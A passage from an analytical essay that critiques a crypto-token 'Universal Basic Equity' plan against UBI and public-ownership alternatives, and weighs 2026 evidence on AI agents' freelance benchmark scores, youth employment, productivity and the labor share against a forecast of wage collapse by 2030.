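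The advice to save for a decade doesn't fit the deadline either. Most of those monthly payments would fall after 2030, when Pal expects wages to have lost much of their value. Pal praises the system for needing "no employer, no state, no permission". Universal Basic Equity is universal in the sense that anyone with a phone could buy tokens, but people without wages or savings can't afford them even now.

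Even if everyone somehow got an equal share, tokens worth $100 trillion divided among 8.2 billion people would come to about $12,200 each. Withdrawing 4% of that a year would provide about $490. This would matter a great deal to the world's poorest people, but nobody in a rich country could live on it.

Actual ownership would be far from equal. If everyone invested a tenth of their pay, people who earn ten times as much could buy ten times as many tokens, and BlackRock can buy them too. Early buyers also take most of the gains, so someone who waited until the market reached $100 trillion would miss the 58-fold rise. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI that replaces labor will entrench those who already hold power and give society less reason to care about everyone else. Pal's plan might let some savers become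 owners, but it wouldn't change that pattern.

A blockchain can also attract many users without enriching its token holders. Equity normally means a share in a company, with a claim on its profits, but a layer-1 token gives no claim on the profits of the agents and companies that use the network. Holders gain when users' fees go to them or reduce the supply of tokens, or when other people will pay more for the token. Agents that make millions of tiny payments will look for the lowest fees, and rival blockchains will compete to offer them. If investors wanted a 4% yearly return on $100 trillion entirely from fees, users would have to pay $4 trillion a year. At a tenth of a cent per payment, that is about 1,300 payments a day for every person on Earth.

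AI agents might make that many payments, but heavy use of a network doesn't guarantee good returns for its owners. Internet traffic soared after 2000, yet many of the companies that had laid the cables went bankrupt. Bitcoin, which makes up more than half of the market's value, could rise without much fee income if people want it as digital gold. But its holders would then be betting on scarcity and would not own a share of the AI economy in any useful sense.

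The electricity tax is the most practical of Pal's four supports and also the hardest to reconcile with his case against UBI. Data centers are large, fixed buildings with electricity meters, so a government can measure how much power they use. If it can tax them, it can tax at least part of the AI economy and pay the money out as UBI. Pal's worry about untraceable income makes more sense for agents that trade across borders with no identity checks, though he wants people to invest in that system.

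The tax wouldn't raise much in 2030. In the International Energy Agency's scenario, data centers use 1,000 terawatt-hours that year, so a tax of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour would raise $50 billion, or about $6 per person worldwide. Paying everyone $1,000 a year would require a tax of about $8.20 per kilowatt-hour, more than 50 times the 15-cent electricity price used in the earlier example. Companies would also have a strong reason to build data centers in countries without the tax.

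### Public ownership of capital

Other writers share Pal's view that people should own part of the AI economy, but would have the state provide the ownership. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, sort the main proposals by how much control they give citizens over capital, the machines, buildings and companies that would produce most income. Pal's plan isn't on their list, but it is easy to compare:

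| Scheme | Who owns the capital | What a person with no savings gets |
|---|---|---|
| UBI | Private owners, whom the state taxes | Regular cash |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state | Dividends or public services |
| Universal basic capital | Citizens, who get it from the state | Shares and their dividends |
| Universal Basic Equity | Whoever buys tokens | Nothing until they can buy some |

Pal thinks states won't be able to collect the money for a UBI. Trammell and Ho discuss a different worry, that states will stop wanting to pay for one. Workers can strike, and their bargaining power may have helped bring about democracy and the welfare state after the Industrial Revolution. They would lose that power if their labor were worth little. Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too pessimistic, because rich countries already support many people who don't work, especially the elderly. They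 also imagine giving each citizen machinery with a "kill switch", so that people could turn it off much as strikers withdraw their labor. Token holders would have no such control, because owning Solana doesn't let anyone shut down a data center or vote on how its owner runs it.

Trammell and Ho leave aside how states would raise the money, so they don't answer Pal's objection directly. But a public fund partly avoids it, because a government that owns shares in a company can collect dividends wherever the company operates, without tracking each sale.

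People could also use a UBI to buy assets, including tokens, so Pal need not treat the two ideas as rivals. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a state might hand out capital instead of cash: people may save too little or invest badly, concentrated ownership can harm everyone else, and a large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of small savers. Bad investing is a particular risk for a plan that puts a tenth of everyone's pay into a market that has just lost 43% of its value.

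Nouriel Roubini, an economist known for predicting the 2008 financial crisis, expects governments either to tax the winners afterward and pay a UBI, or to take stakes in the big technology companies beforehand, which he calls "some form of socialism" (Ma, 2026, *‘Dr. Doom’ Nouriel Roubini says we’re headed for universal basic income*). His timetable is much slower than Pal's. He expects AI and robots to replace a large part of the workforce over 20 to 25 years, and economic growth to reach 10% a year by 2050.

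OpenAI has discussed giving the public a 5% stake, according to a Financial Times report that Ma cites. Such a stake would reach people who have never bought a share or a token, but 5% is small. Paying each of about 340 million Americans $1,000 a year would take $340 billion, so the companies involved would have to pay out $6.8 trillion in dividends, about a fifth of what the US economy now produces in a year.

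## Do jobs and wages so far bear Pal out?

For Pal to be right, AI and robots must become able to do most paid work, and employers must then use them instead of people. By late 2026 AI agents had become much better at paid freelance work. Employers had cut back on hiring young people in some occupations, but there was no sign of a general fall in employment or pay.

### Can AI do the work?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can complete real freelance projects. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already finished, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects include animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and three people compare its work with the professional's. The agent passes if most of them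 think its work meets the brief at least as well as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it.

In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, mostly cheap ones that made up 1.2% of the total value. Agents often handed in corrupt files or unfinished work, such as an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. By July 2026 the best score was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, in results that Anthropic published with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%.

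Better equipment explains part of the rise. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticize its work. An employer could do the same, so the gains are still real.

The index gives no credit for partial success, so it understates how much labor AI can save. An agent that does 90% of a project and botches the rest scores zero, although it might save a freelancer most of a week. But the index also leaves out a lot of work that may be harder to automate. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work and jobs that involve talking to the client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. Their briefs also contain all the information needed to finish the project, whereas employees often have to find out what their boss wants. A score of 41.3% therefore doesn't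 mean that AI could take 41.3% of jobs.

The strongest models did worse in an ordinary workplace. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. However, long projects don't seem safer from automation than short ones. On the Remote Labor Index, agents were no less likely to succeed at projects that had taken people longer.

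Robots have further to go. Driverless taxis are a useful measure because they already do a paid manual job. According to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, a November 2026 article in Fortune, Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week. The company found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes over 270 million driverless miles than comparable human drivers. But in November California barred the cars from freeways after several drove into an area closed for construction.

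If a human driver gives two rides an hour for 40 hours a week, Waymo's cars do the work of a little over 6,000 full-time drivers, while millions of Americans drive for a living. The cars do a single job on streets the company has prepared for, whereas Pal expects humanoid robots that can switch between jobs.

### Are people losing work?

The most detailed evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time US workers each month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could help with or take over.

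They found no widespread job loss. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace:

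1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 19%

The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers have no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 40 rose 11% across all occupations.

The pattern fits Pal's argument in one important respect. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. But firms have mainly hired fewer young people, with little increase in layoffs, and base pay has changed little. The data so far don't show the fall in pay that a wage collapse would involve, although *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the economists' summary of their study, notes that base pay leaves out bonuses and shares.

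It is also unclear how much of the gap AI caused. Google economists blamed interest rates when the study first appeared, as Fortune (2026) reported. Rates probably don't explain all of it, because the gap kept widening long after they peaked and remains when the study's economists control for exposure to higher rates. Education is a stronger objection, because the gap shrinks when they compare occupations with similar levels of education. That may be because graduates are struggling for other reasons, or because AI is best at what people learn at college. Some of the gap also appeared before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

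Findings from other countries are mixed. SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy research, reports that researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the UK. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was making employers cautious.

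Peter McCrory, head of economics at Anthropic, is more skeptical than the Stanford economists. In July 2026 he wrote that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labor market, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and there were about as many job openings as unemployed people. Workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude had seen no larger rise in unemployment than other workers. McCrory didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year.

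McCrory's comparison could miss much of what is happening to young people. US statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who never gets a first job as a programmer doesn't count as an unemployed programmer. If firms adjust by not hiring beginners, unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI can stay low. Still, a general collapse in demand for labor would show up in the overall unemployment rate, and so far it hasn't.

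### Productivity and the labor share

Output per hour has not jumped, as it would have if firms were replacing workers on a large scale and producing as much as before with fewer hours of work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of the range for the past two years and close to the average since the Second World War.

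The labor share seems to support Pal more. Employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026). This puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Korinek's figure of about two thirds is higher largely because economists often count part of self-employed people's earnings as labor income and leave depreciation out of total income.

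A falling labor share doesn't show that AI is replacing workers. The US share has fallen roughly seven percentage points since 2000, mostly before ChatGPT was released. The AI boom can also lower the share even if no one loses a job. When a chipmaker's profits soar, total income rises faster than pay. Gross income also includes the money that companies set aside as their equipment wears out, and data centers use expensive chips that become outdated within a few years.

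Pay can rise even as workers' share of income falls, as long as total income grows fast enough. AI may be holding down pay in some occupations, but the national figure doesn't show that effect separately from everything else.

### Is it too early to tell?

Wilkins calls the claims in Pal's October 2026 post bold and says that "strong claims require even stronger evidence". This is a fair criticism of what Pal says about work, because he gives no figures for jobs or wages. The best available data show a problem for young people in certain occupations, which is a much smaller effect than the one Pal predicts for everyone.

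Pal could reply that data from 2026 can't refute a forecast for 2030, especially since AI has improved so recently. The ADP payroll data end in June 2026, and the best published score on the Remote Labor Index before the July update was about 4%, so the data mostly cover firms that could not yet have handed whole projects to an AI agent.

Companies also take time to adopt a technology after it works. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say AI's future effects will depend partly on how quickly firms and workers adopt it. Close to half of US workers already use AI, but asking a chatbot for help is very different from reorganizing a department around agents.

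Price is another reason for delay. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks can't justify the cost of the best model. The Remote Labor Index roughly shows how quickly this could change. In July the testers allowed the top model up to $150 per project. If an employer spent the full $150 on every attempt and 15.8% succeeded, each usable project would cost about $950, compared with an average human price of $633. At a success rate of 41.3%, the cost would fall to about $363. Before the cost of checking its work, an agent could therefore have gone from too expensive to much cheaper than a freelancer on these projects in four months, though the change would take longer to appear in payroll data.

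This reply is strong enough that healthy employment in 2026 doesn't prove Pal wrong. But slow adoption also makes a 2030 deadline harder to meet. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the best agent's score on the index rose from about 2.5% to about 41%, a roughly 27-fold increase in its odds of success. If the odds rose as much again over the next 13 months, the score would be about 95% by the end of 2027. Progress could well be slower, since the remaining projects may be the hardest. Even if agents reached 95% by then, firms would have to adopt them throughout the economy within three years for Pal's date to hold. If firms needed five years, the change would come at the end of 2032. This estimate covers only work that people can do remotely on a computer.

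### What would a collapse by 2030 require?

Pal has set no threshold, but Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. To reach 20% by the end of 2030, US unemployment would have to rise by about 3.5 percentage points a year from June 2026. In the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis, it rose more slowly, by about 2.7 points a year, and for less than half as long, going from 5% to 10% in 22 months. If McCrory is right that little will happen before the middle of 2027, unemployment would have to rise by about 4.5 points a year after that.

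Chace's definition, in which most people who want paid work can't find it, is far more demanding. The US labor force is about 170 million people, so to meet it, about 78 million of those now working would have to lose their jobs by the end of 2030. That is more than 1.4 million a month, about four times the average pace of job losses after 2008. The US lost jobs even faster in April 2020, about 20 million in one month, but most of them came back once businesses reopened.

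Firms couldn't cause a collapse on this scale just by hiring fewer young people. If working lives last about 40 years, roughly one worker in 40 retires each year. Even if employers stopped hiring newcomers, employment would fall by only about 10% in four years. If the 19% gap for young workers kept growing at its recent pace, it would double by 2030, but that could happen without most people losing their jobs. A collapse would require mass layoffs of experienced workers, whose employment is still growing.

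Wages could also collapse while people kept their jobs. Average hourly pay, after inflation, is roughly the labor share multiplied by output per hour. Starting from a share of 49.6%, the table shows how low the share would have to be in the third quarter of 2030 for pay to stay flat or to halve:

| Yearly growth in output per hour | Labor share if pay stays flat | Labor share if pay halves |
|---|---|---|
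| 2.1%, the current rate | 45.6% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| 10% | 33.9% | 16.9% |

At the current rate of productivity growth, the labor share would have to fall by about 27 percentage points in four years for average pay to halve. It has fallen by seven since 2000. A fall of only four points over the same four years would be enough for average pay to stagnate. Many workers would be worse off even then, because the average can hold steady while pay rises at the top and falls for everyone else.
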